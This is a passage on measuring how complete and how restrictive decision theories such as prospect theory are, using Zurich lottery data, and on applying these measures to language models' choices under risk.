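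Even accurate predictions need a standard of comparison. If a model takes a gamble 55% of the time, nobody can predict its individual answers well. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, dealt with this by comparing a theory's error with the lowest error anyone could achieve:

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

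They used 8,906 certainty equivalents from 179 students in Zurich, who valued 50 lotteries with two outcomes each. The naive prediction was the expected value, which had an average squared error of 103.81. To estimate the lowest achievable error, they predicted each lottery's value from the average that students in the rest of the data gave for the same lottery. This gave 65.58. Prospect theory had an error of 67.38, so its completeness was

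(103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58) = 36.43 / 38.23 = 95%.

Expected utility theory had an error of 99.67, which makes it 11% complete. Nearly all of prospect theory's error comes from differences between students that no theory based only on the lottery could predict.

Completeness depends on which features of the question count as inputs. In the illustration, the gamble's share of choices averaged 54% over the two orders. If the amounts and probabilities are the only inputs, a theory that ignores order and predicts 54% is 100% complete, because no other prediction based on them has a lower error. If order is also an input, the lowest achievable average squared error falls from 0.248 to 0.228. The same theory is then only 8% complete, measured against a naive prediction of 50%, which has an error of 0.25. An experimenter who averages over the two orders before testing a human theory can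 therefore make the theory look far more complete than it is.

This measure is otherwise easier to use for models than for people. An experimenter can ask a model exactly the same question hundreds of times, or read the probabilities directly from the logits, and so determine the lowest achievable error very precisely.

### How much a theory rules out

A theory could also be nearly complete because it is flexible enough to fit almost any data. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) measures this by fitting a theory to 100 randomly generated sets of certainty equivalents for the 25 Zurich lotteries with gains. Each value had to lie between the lottery's two prizes, and a better lottery could never get a lower value than a worse one. The theory's restrictiveness is its error divided by the error of the naive prediction, averaged over the 100 sets. A restrictiveness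 of 0 means the theory fits every set perfectly, and 1 means it does no better than the naive prediction.

| Version of prospect theory | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent and two weighting parameters | 95% | 0.29 |
| Two weighting parameters only | 91% | 0.49 |
| Exponent and gamma | 84% | 0.43 |
| Exponent only (expected utility theory) | 18% | 0.81 |

On random data, the full version of prospect theory had errors that were on average less than a third of the naive model's, so its 95% completeness on the real data is less impressive than it sounds. Dropping the exponent lowers completeness by only four points and makes the theory much more restrictive. With three-outcome lotteries, the restrictiveness of prospect theory rose to 0.50, so more complicated gambles are a harder test of it.

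For language models, the invented data should include choosers who respond to order and wording. No version of prospect theory can fit these choosers, but a framework with a term for each feature can fit many of them. If the real models respond to order in a regular way, the extra terms should raise completeness a lot and lower restrictiveness only a little. The opposite will happen if the terms mostly fit noise. Machine-learning methods also have this weakness, since they generally achieve high completeness through flexibility, according to *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025).

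The two measures don't always pick a winner, because one theory may be more complete and the other more restrictive. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, combines fit and flexibility in a single score, where lower is better:

score = −ln(likelihood of the data under the best fit) + complexity

The complexity term is larger for a theory that can fit more of the possible data sets. Cueva compared expected utility theory with a theory that distorts probabilities but treats money as having constant value. Both had two parameters, but the first had a complexity of 1.88 and the second 5.12. The score therefore favors the second theory only if it makes the data more than about 26 times as likely as the first does. In simulations where expected utility theory was true, this score identified it 99% of the time, compared with 48% for two standard methods that measure complexity only by counting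 parameters and 68% for testing predictions on held-out data. Testing on held-out data can therefore still favor the wrong theory, at least when an experiment includes only 50 lotteries.

### Fixing the parameters in advance

All these comparisons fit each theory's parameters to the data. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, instead takes the parameters from earlier published estimates. With these parameters, in the Zurich data, prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness, disappointment aversion kept 3%, and expected utility theory kept 85%, though its fitted completeness was much lower than prospect theory's to begin with. Einsiedler also requires the situations a theory covers to be specified in advance, so a theory of reasoning models, for example, would get no credit for predicting the choices of conversational ones.

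The same method would directly test whether models share people's attitudes. An experimenter could predict a model's choices using prospect theory with published human parameters, then refit the parameters to the model's choices and see how much the predictions improved. If they hardly improved and completeness was high, the model would choose much as people do. If they improved a lot, the theory's formulas would describe the model's choices, but the human parameter values would not.

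A new framework could use parameters estimated from earlier language models instead of the published human estimates. Its developers would fix the parameters, or a rule for deriving them from a model's size and training, before the next version came out. Prospect theory, with a position bonus and parameters estimated from the same earlier models, would also be used to predict the new version's choices. The new framework would beat prospect theory if its predictions were more accurate across several formats, without refitting.
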